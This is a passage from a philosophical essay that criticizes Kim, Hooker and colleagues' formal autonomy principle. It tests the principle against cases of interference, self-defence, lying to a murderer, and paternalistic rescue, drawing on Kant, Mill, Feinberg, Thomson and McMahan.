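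Smith's conclusion is also much weaker than the autonomy principle. Both of his moral reasons are pro tanto, and either can outweigh the other. The reason not to interfere is stronger the more an interference undermines someone's exercise of her capacities. In Smith's example, causing extreme agony may leave a person unable to act at all, whereas causing a pain too faint to affect what she can do is not interference. There is no sharp boundary in the range of cases between these two. He thinks people who need a definite answer may have to settle on a social rule, which is roughly what the guests at the party needed.

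What Smith should say about the brie is less obvious. He protects, among other capacities, the capacity to realize one's desires, and Ben has just failed to realize one of his. If that counts as interference, Smith faces a familiar difficulty. Ideal agents want to avoid interfering with others only when those others are not interfering themselves, so each guest would lose protection against the other by reaching for the slice. It seems better to say that Ben used his capacities well but didn't get the slice. Even if Ann did interfere slightly, her reason to live as she likes could outweigh that interference.

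In another respect, Smith's view protects more than that of Kim and colleagues. His two reasons concern every being that can know something about the world and act on its desires, including infants and many animals. An infant has no action plan as the autonomy principle defines it, because she can't yet give reasons for what she does. The principle therefore doesn't protect her until she is older, except perhaps through the plans she will have then.

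Davis accepts Smith's framework for the sake of argument but thinks the ban on interference should be stronger. He argues that non-interference is always required and helping only sometimes. We could improve the capacities of a great many people. Someone obliged to do all she could for them would have little left for her other aims, and the conflict would disorder her psychology, so an ideal agent would not have this obligation. Not interfering creates no such conflict, because to satisfy everyone's claim to it, Davis says, "All you need to do is nothing at all." He suggests that helping might become a requirement when, for example, one has promised it.

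The argument depends on a narrow idea of interference. Kim and colleagues hold that a driver who sees a pedestrian dash in front of his car violates the pedestrian's autonomy if he does *not* brake, so under their principle doing nothing is not always enough. Davis also seems to allow exceptions. Before arguing that non-interference always binds, he defends only a presumption against interfering with people to protect their capacities, and he suggests that this presumption may fail for a drug user whose choice conflicts badly with the rest of his aims. In a 2025 chapter that does not discuss Davis, Smith says outright that helping sometimes outweighs not interfering.

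### Capacities and plans

These comparisons suggest that Kim and colleagues went wrong by moving from protecting the capacity to act to protecting the content of each plan. Someone who respects Ben as an agent has good reason not to drug him, enslave him or break his legs, but it doesn't follow that she must let him have the brie. Kim and colleagues call murder, enslavement and serious injury extreme violations of autonomy because they interfere with many ethical plans. On that account, murder differs from taking the brie mainly in how many plans it interferes with. Gewirth, O'Neill and Smith can all say that murder differs in kind, because it destroys the victim's ability to plan anything.

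The 2021 argument would still fail if we rewrote it to concern capacities from the start. If Ann disables Ben for certain reasons, she must agree that he may disable her for the same reasons. That is a horrible thing to agree to, but it does not contradict her plans, since she can still plan to act unless somebody has such reasons to disable her. The step from "others may" to "I decide that I fail" is no better than before. To make the argument work, we would need something like Gewirth's claim that no agent can regard her own agency as dispensable, and we would still have to explain why others owe her respect for it.

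We also can't protect the capacity and ignore the plans. If all of a person's plans failed because of other people, he would have a capacity to act in name only. A pickpocket who takes ten dollars from a rich man leaves the man as able to think, choose and act as before, yet nearly everyone would say that the pickpocket has wronged him. Davis cites the philosopher Arthur Ripstein, who distinguishes interfering with a person from changing the circumstances in which he chooses. When Ann takes the last slice of cheese, she only changes Ben's circumstances. To say that the pickpocket does more than that, we must already know that the money belonged to the rich man in a way that the cheese never belonged to Ben.

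## Stopping people who are doing wrong

A passer-by who grabs a pickpocket's wrist also makes a plan fail, because the pickpocket can't take the wallet while she is holding his hand. Hardly anyone thinks that she wrongs him, so a principle that forbids thwarting plans needs an exception for people like her. Kim and colleagues' principle makes this exception by protecting only "ethical" plans, which excludes a plan to pick pockets.

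### Why unethical plans have no protection

The exclusion follows from the authors' theory of action, in which nobody acts without coherent reasons. Hooker treats ethical principles as conditions that reasons must meet to be coherent. So someone whose plan breaks an ethical principle isn't, strictly speaking, acting, and has no action plan to interfere with.

Hooker and Kim give the example of stopping someone from stealing a bicycle from a rack. The thief plans to take a bicycle whenever he wants one, and a bystander plans to hold on to any bicycle she sees a thief taking. Both sets of reasons can apply at once, and he can't ride away while she holds the bicycle, so by the consistency test alone, she would be wrong to stop him. But his plan fails the generalization principle, since people would stop leaving bicycles in racks if everyone took them at will, so she isn't interfering with an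 ethical plan.

The exclusion also removes protection from many people who are not thieves. Hooker and Kim apply it to anyone who hasn't formed a clear rationale, which may include a man wandering around with no purpose. It also covers every plan that fails the utilitarian principle, including plans that are merely imprudent. McDonald complains that this principle may rule out anything short of a saintly life. If he is right, a woman who could be helping at a hospital has no ethical plan when she goes to the cinema instead, and a stranger who bars her way does not violate her autonomy. The stranger's plan probably fails the utilitarian principle too, but under this theory the only objection to it is that he wastes welfare, not that he wrongs her by interfering with her evening.

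### A walker, an attacker and a defender

The recursive definition of an unethical plan is easier to test as a formula. In their earlier preprint, Kim and colleagues put the definition in a footnote, among complications that they thought inessential to how ethics and observation fit together. The most natural way to make it precise is

U(p) ↔ F(p) ∨ ∃q(p ↪ q ∧ ¬U(q))

Here U(p) means plan p is unethical, F(p) means p fails the generalization or utilitarian principle, and p ↪ q means p interferes with q. A plan is unethical exactly when it fails one of those principles or interferes with an ethical plan.

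Suppose a walker plans to cross the park on his way home. An attacker plans to knock down anyone who annoys him, and the walker has annoyed him. A defender plans to hold back anyone she sees attacking somebody. The definition gives these verdicts:

1. The attacker's plan does more harm than leaving people alone, so it fails the utilitarian principle and is unethical.
2. The walker's plan passes both principles. It conflicts only with the attacker's plan, which is unethical, so the walker's plan is ethical.
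3. The defender's plan also passes both principles and conflicts only with the attacker's, so it is ethical too.

If the attacker then decides to hit the defender too, that plan is unethical because it interferes with an ethical one. All of this seems right.

This depends, though, on the attacker failing one of the other principles. Suppose a large crowd enjoys the attack so much that the attacker can rationally believe it increases total welfare. The one-way relation of interference from 2018 still gives the right answer. The walker interferes with nobody, so his plan is ethical. The attacker interferes with the walker, so his plan is not, and the defender may stop him. But under the symmetric test of 2021, the walk home and the attack are incompatible with each other, so two sets of verdicts fit the definition equally well. Either the walker and the defender have ethical plans and the attacker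 doesn't, or the attacker does and they don't.

### Two swimmers and one lifebuoy

Now suppose that two swimmers, Clare and Dan, reach for a lifebuoy that can hold only one of them. Each plans to take it if it is within reach. Either might stay afloat without it until a boat comes, and neither knows who is the stronger swimmer, so both plans pass the generalization and utilitarian principles. Applying the definition step by step gives:

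1. Neither plan fails those two principles, so count both as ethical for now.
2. Each plan interferes with an ethical plan, so both are unethical.
3. Neither plan interferes with an ethical plan any longer, so both are ethical.
4. Each plan interferes with an ethical plan again, so both are unethical.

The steps alternate forever. The one-way relation doesn't help, because each swimmer's taking the buoy really does block the other's.

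We could instead look for verdicts on both plans that fit the definition together. The two swimmers' plans can't both be ethical, since each would then interfere with an ethical plan. They can't both be unethical either, since neither would then have anything wrong with it. The only verdicts that fit are that Clare's plan is ethical and Dan's isn't, or the reverse. But Clare and Dan have the same reasons for doing the same thing, so under the theory's universality of reason, either both are justified or neither is. The last slice of brie raises much the same problem.

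A fairly simple repair is to start from plans that interfere with nobody, work outwards, and protect only the plans that this procedure shows to be ethical. The procedure never reaches Clare's plan or Dan's, so neither is protected and both may swim for the buoy, which is the right answer. The walker keeps his protection even when the crowd enjoys the attack, as long as interference is one-way. Under the 2021 test, the procedure would never reach his plan either, and the attacker could knock him down without violating his autonomy. So the repair needs the one-way relation that was dropped in 2021 and had never been analysed.

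### The attacker's plans for tomorrow

Suppose the defender in the park can stop the attacker only by breaking his leg. The attacker had planned to play football on Saturday, which would harm nobody, and the broken leg prevents it. The defender needn't know about this plan. Kim and colleagues assume that a pedestrian in front of a moving car has many plans that death or serious injury would defeat, and the same must be true of an attacker. So the defender violates his autonomy, even though his plan to attack was not protected. Prison defeats many more harmless plans than a broken leg does.

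Hooker noticed part of this problem. He says that coercion respects autonomy when it prevents "only unethical behavior". On his view, a robot may grab its owner's arm to stop him stealing a phone, but may not lock him in a closet to stop him putting false numbers on his tax form, because the closet also prevents him from doing many ethical things. He seems right about the closet, but the same reasoning rules out prison for almost any crime and almost every serious wound inflicted in self-defence. Yet Kim and colleagues say that coercion in self-defence is ethical.

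A defender of the principle could say that the attacker planned to play football only *if he was fit*, but the same reasoning would imply that the attacker doesn't violate the walker's autonomy, since the walker planned to go home only if he was fit. Hooker's principle of implied consent does better, because the attacker would presumably break the leg of someone attacking him and so consents to the same treatment. But his protection then depends on how violent he would be in his own defence. The principle would still protect the plan to play on Saturday if the attacker would never hurt anyone to save himself.

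The best reply is probably that the attacker could have kept his plan for Saturday by leaving the walker alone. He put the plan at risk, and the defender shouldn't have to protect it by leaving the walker undefended. But the authors' exclusion removes protection from a plan only when something is wrong with *that plan*, and nothing is wrong with playing football. The reply needs a different exclusion, under which people can lose protection for their innocent plans because of what they do to others.

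### How much force

If wrongdoers do lose that protection, we need to know how much of it they lose. If none of a person's plans were protected while he was doing wrong, a bystander could shoot the bicycle thief without violating his autonomy. That exclusion is too permissive, but one that covers only the unethical plan is too restrictive.

Kim and colleagues write that coercion can be ethical when it is *necessary* to prevent unethical behaviour. But this limit doesn't follow from their argument for the exclusion. If the thief has no action plan, neither twisting his arm nor shouting at him interferes with one. Hooker and Kim allow that stopping him might be unethical "for other reasons", but don't name any.

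Such reasons most likely come from the utilitarian principle. If a shout would make the thief drop the bicycle, twisting his arm causes needless pain. Killing him would do far more harm than the loss of a bicycle. These are rough versions of the two limits that most writers on self-defence accept. *Necessity* requires the defender to use no more harm than she needs, and *proportionality* requires that the harm not be excessive for what she is protecting.

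The utilitarian principle gives an attacker's losses the same weight as his victim's. If two men set out to kill a woman and she can survive only by killing both, their two deaths outweigh hers and she must let them kill her. The philosopher Jeff McMahan describes a less extreme case where a victim can either break the threatener's arm or do a smaller harm to an innocent bystander. McMahan says the victim should break the arm, although this does more harm, because the threatener has made himself liable to it. Under the utilitarian principle, the victim should hurt the bystander instead. The autonomy principle protects the bystander only if the harm would necessarily defeat one of his plans.

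### Forfeiture and liability

The ethics of self-defence usually starts from people's rights not to be killed or injured, whatever they are planning. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Defense* (2021) describes two ways of justifying harm to someone who has such a right. The first is that the harm is a lesser evil, as when an engineer diverts a runaway trolley from five people towards one workman. The workman keeps his right not to be killed, so the engineer needs to prevent much more harm than he causes, and many people think the workman is owed compensation.

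The second justification is liability. A man tries to kill someone out of jealousy, and the victim can survive only by throwing a grenade at him. Killing the attacker saves no more lives than letting him succeed, but he is not wronged, is owed no compensation and may not fight back. Many philosophers say that he has forfeited his right not to be killed. Others say that nobody ever had a right against defensive force in a case like this, so he had nothing to forfeit.

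Either view deals with the attacker's Saturday football more easily than the autonomy principle does, because the defender doesn't have to examine each of his plans. He normally has a right that she not break his leg, but he loses it by attacking the walker. If he then misses the match, she hasn't wronged him, even though there was nothing wrong with his plan to play.

Forfeiture can also be limited. Kimberly Kessler Ferzan argues in *Forfeiture and Self-Defense* that an aggressor who chooses to violate someone's rights loses only his claims against injuries that the defender knows will prevent the violation, not his whole "right to life". On her account, necessity and proportionality help determine what he forfeits. Steinhoff (2015), in *Self-Defense and the Necessity Condition*, disagrees about necessity. He thinks innocent aggressors forfeit only their right against necessary force, while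 culpable ones, by a principle of reciprocity, also forfeit certain rights against unnecessary force. He separates the question of whether such force wrongs the aggressor from whether it is justified. Jonathan Quong similarly warns against confusing liability with all-things-considered permissibility.

Hooker and Kim's remark that stopping a wrongdoer may be wrong for other reasons is not an evasion in itself. Steinhoff also allows that a culpable aggressor may have no complaint of his own against unnecessary force. But Steinhoff explains which rights the aggressor gives up, while the exclusion specifies only which plans were protected.

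Judith Jarvis Thomson's *Self-Defense* (1991) illustrates necessity with an example. A man who hates you is chasing you across a meadow in a truck, and you have an antitank gun. You may blow up the truck if you must, but if waving the gun and shouting would stop him, you ought to do that instead. Proportionality follows from the fact that some rights are more stringent than others. You may not kill a thief to keep your wallet or your hat, even if he is a villain.

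Thomson also thinks that a stranger may generally defend you whenever you may defend yourself, but she makes an exception for autonomy. She thinks people should sometimes fight their own battles, even if they lose some, but not when their lives are at stake. The autonomy principle has trouble allowing for threats to life. If the walker in the park has decided to face his attacker alone and his plan passes the other tests, the principle forbids the defender to take over, however dangerous the attacker is.

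### Innocent threats

The cases are harder when the person who threatens you is doing nothing wrong. In one of Thomson's examples, you are lying in the sun on your deck when a villain pushes a fat man off the cliff above. The falling man will crush you to death and survive, unless you shift your awning so that he falls past you onto the road and dies.

Under the theory, the falling man isn't carrying out an unethical plan, because he isn't acting at all, any more than a person who hiccups is. But he surely has ethical plans for tomorrow, and shifting the awning would defeat them. The autonomy principle therefore requires you to lie still. Some careful theories of self-defence also require this, but for a different reason. They distinguish the falling man from a murderer, whereas the principle as written protects the murderer's innocent plans just as much.

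Thomson thinks you may shift the awning. Her argument is roughly this:

1. You have a right that the man not kill you.
2. If he kills you, he violates that right, although he isn't at fault and isn't even doing anything.
3. He will kill you unless you kill him.
4. So he has no right that you not kill him.

Most of the dispute is about the second step. Critics say that if a person can violate rights just by falling, then a falling stone can too. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that Thomson could restrict her claim to moral agents, since someone who forgets a lunch appointment fails in a duty without exercising agency. It also raises the more awkward case of someone who maliciously blocks a victim's escape from a fire, who is plausibly liable to defensive harm. If fault and agency don't matter, someone who does so innocently should be liable too, but Thomson says that he isn't.

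The four main accounts the encyclopedia describes differ on who is liable. Besides the jealous murderer, it discusses a homeowner who reasonably mistakes a harmless visitor for the visitor's murderous twin and takes aim at him, a careful driver whose well-kept car goes out of control towards a pedestrian, and a person whom the wind blows down a well onto someone at the bottom.

| What makes someone liable | Murderer | Homeowner | Driver | Falling person |
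|---|---|---|---|---|
| Being to blame for an unjust threat (culpability account) | yes | no | no | no |
| Being about to violate a right, with or without fault (Thomson's causal account) | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Being morally responsible for an unjust threat (McMahan's responsibility account) | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Being responsible, and treating the victim as if he lacked a right he has (Quong's moral status account) | yes | yes | no | no |

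The driver's case is the most disputed. McMahan holds her liable because she knew driving was risky and chose to drive, so it is fairer for her to bear the harm than for the pedestrian to. But the pedestrian also chose to walk beside a road. Quong replies that everyone benefits from a practice of careful driving, so pedestrians have no right that others refrain from driving carefully. Unlike the driver, the homeowner wrongly treats her visitor as someone who has lost his right not to be shot.

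We may be permitted to kill even a person who isn't liable. In "Killing in Self-Defense" (2009), Quong argues that people may give their own lives extra weight, which can make it permissible to kill an innocent threat. Thomson had already rejected an earlier argument of this kind. She sees no reason why a permission based on the special importance of my own life to me should apply only to killing people who will otherwise kill me. A starving prisoner could use it to justify eating a baby. She also thinks that if I may do something to save my own life, I may do it to save someone I love.

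The autonomy principle works better for bystanders. In another of Thomson's cases, you are running from a gunman and the only way out is a bridge that holds one person. A man is already standing on it. Thomson says that you may not rush onto the bridge and topple him into the valley, and the principle also forbids this, because you would defeat his ethical plans. For the same reason, you may not take the lifebuoy from Dan once he has it and is relying on it to stay alive. Kant thinks it is wrong for a shipwrecked man to shove another off a plank to save himself, but that no court should punish him, because a death sentence could never frighten anyone more than certain drowning.

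### What wrongdoers are to blame for

Hooker gives the mosquito as an example of something that doesn't act. It bites because of its chemistry and biology, not for reasons of its own. We swat mosquitoes but don't blame them. If a murderer doesn't act either, it is hard to see why we should blame him. The British philosopher Henry Sidgwick raised much the same difficulty about Kant in the nineteenth century. If people are free only when they do what reason requires, then wrongdoers aren't free, and we can't hold them responsible.

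One could reply that a murderer, unlike a mosquito, is *capable* of acting, but this doesn't explain why murder is so much worse than shoplifting. Hooker describes ethics as a call to use the capacity to act, so perhaps we blame the murderer for not using it, much as we blame a driver who falls asleep at the wheel. But a shoplifter fails to use it in exactly the same way. A murderer who spends weeks choosing his weapon also isn't much like a sleeping driver, and it's odd to describe his fault as a failure to act.

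The American philosopher Christine Korsgaard offers a more promising view in *Self-Constitution* (2009), where she treats a bad action as a defective action. Just as a badly built house is still a house, a murder is still an action, and we can blame the murderer for it. Anyone who accepts this view, however, can no longer say that an unethical plan isn't a plan, and needs another reason why other people may defeat it.

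In the *Doctrine of Right*, the first part of his *Metaphysics of Morals* (1797), Kant argues that people may use coercion to stop wrongdoing. He calls an act right if it can coexist with everyone's freedom under a universal law. A wrongful act hinders that freedom, so coercion that opposes it is "hindering a hindrance to freedom" and is therefore consistent with freedom. Kant can accept that a thief chooses to steal, has reasons for doing so, and can be held responsible by a court. Others may stop the thief because his choice leaves too little room for theirs.

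Kant's argument also avoids testing each plan separately, since it concerns whether people's outward freedom can coexist under common rules. But we need an account of those rules, including who owns the bicycle, before we can use the argument to identify the thief as the one who hinders freedom. It also isn't obvious how much force the argument allows. Hindering a hindrance might mean using only the force needed to remove it. Yet when Kant discusses killing someone who unjustly attacks one's life, he says that recommending moderation belongs to ethics, not to right. This is close to Hooker and Kim's view that force against a wrongdoer can be wrong without violating his autonomy.

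### The murderer at the door

In Kant's most notorious case, from "On a Supposed Right to Lie from Philanthropy" (1797), a murderer pursuing a householder's friend asks the householder whether the friend is inside. Kant says the householder may not lie, even to save the friend. If the householder says the friend has gone out, and the friend really has slipped away unseen, the murderer may find him in the street and kill him. Kant holds that the householder would then share responsibility for the death.

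Kant agrees, however, that the householder does no wrong *to the murderer*, who has no right to demand an answer. He says the lie wrongs humanity in general, because lies undermine the trust on which contracts and all rights based on them depend. This makes his view stranger in one respect, because the householder may apparently bar the door by force, which hinders a hindrance to freedom, but may not send the murderer away with a lie.

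The autonomy principle does not forbid locking a door to stop a murderer or lying to him, because his plan is unethical. A lie can also avoid interfering with his innocent plans, since it need only stop him from finding his victim.

The lie must also pass the generalization principle, and Hooker argues that a very similar lie does. In his account, employees in an Amsterdam office building told the Nazi police that they didn't know where Anne Frank and her family were, although the family was hiding in that building. The employees lied to avoid giving the family away, and they would still achieve this if everyone with the same reason lied, even if the police stopped believing such answers. That may be too optimistic, since police who expected lies might search every building.

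Korsgaard gives a different argument in "The Right to Lie: Kant on Dealing with Evil" (1986). A murderer who questions a householder is already relying on deception, because he must suppose that the householder doesn't know what he is planning. He would therefore expect a truthful answer even if everyone lied to murderers. The lie would still work, so Kant's universal law test permits it. This argument wouldn't cover the Amsterdam case so easily, because the police made no secret of who they were.

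Korsgaard thinks that another of Kant's principles, to treat people as ends and never merely as means, does forbid the lie, since nobody can agree to being deceived. She resolves the conflict by treating that principle as an ideal for how people should live together, which we may have to depart from when we face evil. Under the authors' exclusion, the householder may also lie, but has nothing to regret about it because the murderer has no real plan to respect.

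## Protecting people from dangers they do not know about

If a man steps into the road without noticing a car, Kim and colleagues allow a bystander to drag him back because he planned to cross only if no car was coming. The bystander cannot justify this by calling the man's plan unethical, since the man is doing nothing wrong.

### The clear road and the unseen car

Hooker and Kim work through two versions of the case. In both of them Ben sets out across the street to catch a bus, and Ann grabs his arm and pulls him back. In the first version the road is clear. In the second, a car is coming that Ben hasn't noticed, and Ann has already shouted a warning that he didn't hear. Write

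- B(b): Ben wants to get to the bus stop across the street.
- K(b): cars are approaching that would endanger Ben.
- X(b): Ben crosses the street.
- H(a, b): Ann pulls Ben off the street.

Ben has the same plan in both versions:

B(b) ∧ ¬K(b) ⇒ X(b)

On the clear road, Hooker and Kim give Ann the plan

B(b) ∧ ¬K(b) ∧ X(b) ⇒ H(a, b)

Ann's conditions for acting include both of the pedestrian's, so his reasons and hers can both apply at the same time. But he can't cross the street while she is pulling him off it. Ann therefore violates his autonomy.

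It would be strange to pull someone back *because* he wants to catch a bus and the road is clear. But the verdict is the same if Ann pulls him back because she wants to chat, since she can want to chat while he wants to catch his bus.

When the car is coming, Ann's plan is

K(b) ∧ X(b) ⇒ H(a, b)

For this to violate Ben's autonomy, Ann would have to believe that his conditions and hers could hold together:

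□P(B(b) ∧ ¬K(b) ∧ K(b) ∧ X(b))

The two conditions can't both hold, because K(b) and ¬K(b) contradict each other. Ann has stopped Ben by force, but his plan did not cover this moment, and he stepped out only because he thought it did. The 2021 version gives the same result. The two actions are still incompatible, so the rescue is permissible only because the conditions exclude each other.

### Mill's bridge and Feinberg's soft paternalism

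Mill had used a similar case in *On Liberty*. Someone is about to cross a bridge that is known to be unsafe, and there is no time to warn him. Mill says that anyone may seize him and turn him back without really infringing his liberty, because liberty means doing what one wants, and the man "does not desire to fall into the river."

If the bridge is only risky, Mill thinks the walker alone can judge whether his reason for crossing is worth the risk, and others should warn him but not hold him back. Mill makes exceptions for children and for people who are delirious or too excited or absorbed to think properly.

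The American philosopher Joel Feinberg turned the idea into a doctrine about what the law may forbid. Feinberg (1971), in *Legal Paternalism*, favours a reading of Mill that gives each person authority over his own life, including the right to be wrong, much as a country has authority over its territory. *Mill versus Paternalism* quotes his conclusion that the state may prevent people from harming themselves only when their conduct is substantially nonvoluntary, or temporarily while it finds out whether it is. He later defended this view as soft paternalism in *Harm to Self* (1986). Shafer-Landau (2005), in *Liberalism and Paternalism*, calls that book the most thorough critique of legal paternalism by a liberal philosopher. *Joel Feinberg and the Justification of Hard Paternalism* explains that, under this doctrine, harm that a person voluntarily accepts is never a good reason for a criminal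 prohibition.

The formal version avoids a gap in Mill's explanation. The man on the bridge doesn't want to fall into the river, but he does want to get across, and turning him back frustrates that desire. Mill doesn't say why only the first desire counts. If the man has a single conditional plan, to cross *if the bridge will hold*, we don't have to choose between his desires.

The autonomy principle also accounts for Feinberg's temporary interventions. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's version of the case, the man on the bridge speaks only Japanese, so nobody can tell him about the danger. A soft paternalist would hold him back to find out whether he knows. If he does know and wants to go on, perhaps to kill himself, the soft paternalist must let him. The autonomy principle gives the same answer without a special rule. At first Ann can rationally believe that the man means to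 cross only if the bridge is safe, so she isn't compelled to believe that she is defeating his plan. Once he makes it clear that he knows about the danger, she can no longer believe this and has to let go.

The formula fits less well in other respects. Mill permits the interference only when there is no time for a warning, and Hooker and Kim's bystander shouts first, but the formula doesn't require a warning. If Ann could stop Ben with a word and grabs him anyway, she still satisfies it. Her motive doesn't matter either, so she would satisfy it even if she pulled him out of the way only to protect the paintwork on her brother's car.

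Feinberg's doctrine also covers people whom the formula misses. Suppose a gangster threatens to hurt a man's brother unless the man crosses the bridge, whatever its condition. The man knows that the bridge is unsafe, and he plans to cross it anyway. Feinberg would say that his choice is not voluntary enough to bar others from stopping him. The autonomy principle forbids stopping him, because that would defeat his plan, unless something else is wrong with the plan.

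### The fact or the belief

Ben could have planned to cross if no car *was* coming, or if he *believed* that no car was coming. Write N(b) for "Ben believes that no car is coming." On the second reading his plan is

B(b) ∧ N(b) ⇒ X(b)

and the conditions that must be able to hold together for a violation are

B(b) ∧ N(b) ∧ K(b) ∧ X(b)

They can be true at the same time, as they are when Ben steps in front of a car he hasn't seen. So the second reading forbids Ann from saving him.

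Kim and colleagues write the condition as a fact, "There are cars approaching b", and do not discuss the alternative, but their account of reasons supports this choice. They say that reasons are the considerations an agent uses to justify his actions, not the psychological causes of those actions. Ben's belief helps to cause his stepping out, but he would justify crossing by saying that the road is empty. He also looks both ways because he cares whether cars are coming. If his condition were only that he saw no car, he could meet it by shutting his eyes.

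A stronger reason comes from the generalization principle. The watch thief's plan fails because he couldn't get away with stealing if everyone stole when they could. If his condition were only that he *believed* he could get away with it, his plan would pass, because an overconfident thief could keep believing this even after shops installed alarms. The theory therefore needs conditions about facts to rule out theft as well as to permit rescue.

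The argument for the belief reading is that people can't act on facts they don't know about. Hooker and Kim require each condition to be necessary, so that Ben is not committed to crossing when a car is coming. Yet he does step out when a car is coming if he doesn't see it. If a plan is supposed to predict what he will do, his belief that no car is coming is the better condition. But Hooker and Kim use plans to describe what an agent takes to justify an action, and for that purpose the fact that no car is coming is better.

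Ben's plan could also contain both conditions, so that he crosses if the road is clear and he believes it is. Ann may still pull him out of the way of the car, because a plan that has ¬K(b) as a condition can't apply when K(b) is true.

### Dangers that never crossed his mind

Most people think about cars when they cross a road. Suppose a storm has brought down a live power cable in Ben's path. He wants to catch the bus and no cars are coming, so both of his conditions hold. Ann's reason for pulling him back is that he is about to step on a live cable, which can be true while both conditions hold. The formula therefore forbids her to save him from the cable, though it lets her save him from a car.

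Hooker and Kim's demand for the most general plan counts against the obvious repair, which is to say that Ben really planned to cross if *nothing* in the road would seriously hurt him. "No danger of any kind" holds in fewer situations than "no dangerous cars", so a plan with that condition is less general. By their rule, if "cross if there are no dangerous cars" is Ben's plan, then "cross if there is no danger" is not.

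A defender has to deny that the first description was ever accurate, on the grounds that Ben's conditions must be jointly sufficient and he hadn't decided to cross a road with a live cable in it. The claim about his decision seems true, but only because he would have refused if he had known about the cable. Kim and colleagues describe reasons as considerations that the agent *consciously* uses, and Ben never consciously considered cables.

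Hooker is more flexible about this. He points out that we spend relatively little time deliberating and do things like driving and brushing our teeth largely by habit. He still counts these as exercises of agency, so long as we choose when to start. If we can act without thinking through every step, we can presumably also plan without listing everything that might go wrong. So it is reasonable to think Ben's plan includes a general condition that nothing will kill him on the way to the bus stop.

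Mill's cruder explanation is that the man on the bridge doesn't want to fall into the river. This is true even if he never wondered whether the bridge would hold, so the explanation needs no such change.

### A patient who thinks the drug is poison

Suppose a patient refuses a drug because she thinks it is poison. She is wrong, and without the drug she will become seriously ill. On the fact reading, her plan is to refuse the drug if it is poison. Her doctor plans to inject it if she needs it and it is not poison. These conditions cannot both be met, just as Ann's and Ben's cannot, so the doctor may hold her down and inject her.

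Few people would accept this. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a similar mistake that seems to justify force. A man is about to jump from a window because he believes he will float gently to the ground. A weak paternalist, who will correct mistakes about facts but not about values, would restrain him. She would not restrain him if he were jumping because he thought it important to be spontaneous.

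One difference is that restraining the man gives others a chance to talk to him and can end as soon as he understands, while nobody can take back an injection. The patient is also already talking to her doctor, so Mill's excuse that there was no time for a warning doesn't apply. The doctor should tell her what the drug is. If she understands the explanation but doesn't believe it, it isn't clear whether soft paternalism counts her as informed. Under the formula, the doctor may use force whenever he is right about the drug, whether or not she believes him.

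A patient's refusal of a drug may not count as a plan that someone else could defeat by injecting her. In Hooker and Kim's monitoring case, a patient may plan not to report his refusal *himself*, and the system can report it without interfering with that plan. By the same reasoning, a patient who only plans not to take the drug herself can still carry out that plan while someone else injects her.

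The best reply is that she has another plan, to keep her arm away from any needle she hasn't agreed to. That plan's condition is met whatever is in the syringe, so the doctor would violate her autonomy. Ben might similarly plan to shake off anyone who grabs him without permission, but he would almost certainly make an exception for someone saving him from a car. So the two cases differ because of plans that neither person may ever have put into words.

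### When the rescuer is wrong

Now suppose Ann mistakes a reflection in a shop window for an approaching car. She pulls Ben off a clear road and he misses his bus. Her plan was still to pull him back if a car was coming, and it passes the test as before because the contradiction between K(b) and ¬K(b) doesn't depend on whether there is a car.

That may be fair to Ann if anyone could have made the same mistake. But she would also pass if she hadn't bothered to look properly. The test refers to what she can rationally believe, but only about whether his conditions and hers could both hold, not about whether a car is coming. Her carelessness doesn't count against her under the utilitarian principle either, because that principle is applied to an action under the conditions stated in the plan, which include the car.

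We could try to hold Ann responsible for her evidence by making her condition "if I believe that a car is coming." The possible combinations are as follows:

| Ben crosses if | Ann pulls him back if | Can both hold? | Verdict on Ann's plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| no car is coming | a car is coming | no | permitted |
| he believes no car is coming | a car is coming | yes | forbidden |
| no car is coming | she believes a car is coming | yes | forbidden |
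| he believes no car is coming | she believes a car is coming | yes | forbidden |

In the third row, the principle forbids Ann's plan even if she clearly sees a real car, because she *could* have been mistaken and the test is only whether the conditions could hold together. The same problem affects the machines that Kim and colleagues have in mind. A designer can write a rule that begins "if a car is approaching", but the machine will act whenever its sensors indicate one, rightly or wrongly. To permit any rescue, the theory has to state both people's conditions as facts, and it then needs a separate duty to check those facts carefully.

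### Who decides what the plan contains

McDonald objects that a machine applying the test would need to understand people's psychology to know which conditions they think justify an action. A human rescuer needs to understand this too, and she may have a motive for getting it wrong.

Suppose a woman plans to marry a man if they will be happy together. Her father is sure, perhaps rightly, that they won't be, and he hides her passport so that she can't travel to the wedding. If the couple's future happiness is a condition of her plan, he can reason exactly as Ann does, concluding that the plan doesn't apply and so he isn't interfering with it.

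Interfering seems wrong here because his daughter wants to judge for herself whether she will be happy. Her condition is that *she thinks* they will be happy, and this holds even if she is mistaken. Ben has no such wish to judge for himself whether a car is coming, and would take a stranger's word for it. So neither the fact reading nor the belief reading is right for every plan. Which reading is right depends on whether the person cares about making the judgement herself, and she is usually the best authority on whether she does.

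The father might reply that deep down his daughter agrees with him. In *Internal and External Paternalism*, Ben-Moshe distinguishes between judging a person mistaken by standards within her own evaluative point of view and judging her by standards wholly outside it. He counts a person's "true" or "ideal" self as part of her point of view. A father who appeals to his daughter's true self can therefore claim to be using her standards, though he has never asked her what they are.

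The formula makes interference too easy to justify. Ann or the father passes if they *can* rationally believe that the other person's plan contains the condition that would permit the interference, so any doubt about the plan counts in favour of whoever interferes. Hooker sets a higher standard for implied consent, which we may attribute to people only when rationality *requires* us to. Applying that standard to hidden conditions as well would rule out the father's interference, because he is hardly required to think that his daughter means her decision to depend on the facts. Ann could still save Ben from the car, but she would need a separate permission, like Feinberg's, to hold a stranger at a bridge while she finds out what he knows.

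Even the higher standard would still allow another abuse. A spiteful driver could keep Ben on the kerb all afternoon by driving towards him whenever he tried to cross. Since Ben plans to cross only when no car is coming, the driver never interferes with that plan and only keeps its condition from being met.

### When the person already knows

If Ben shouts back that he has seen the car and is going to run across anyway, Ann can no longer say that his plan excludes this situation. She may hold on to him for as long as it takes to understand what he said. After that, she has no more right to stop him than she had when the road was clear.

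So this justification permits force only as a substitute for information that couldn't reach the person in time. It still covers many cases, including most emergency rescues of people who don't know what is about to happen to them, but it doesn't cover people who would go ahead even if they knew. Mill draws much the same line in discussing the sale of poisons. He would let the law require a warning label, because a buyer "cannot wish not to know" that the drug is poisonous. But he rejects requiring every buyer to have a doctor's certificate, because that would sometimes keep the drug from people who know what it is and have a legitimate use for it.

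## Overriding informed choices for a person's own good

Suppose Ben does see the car. He thinks there is about a one-in-fifty chance that it will kill him, decides that catching the bus is worth it, and steps out. His plan is now to cross whenever he wants to catch the bus, whether or not cars are coming:

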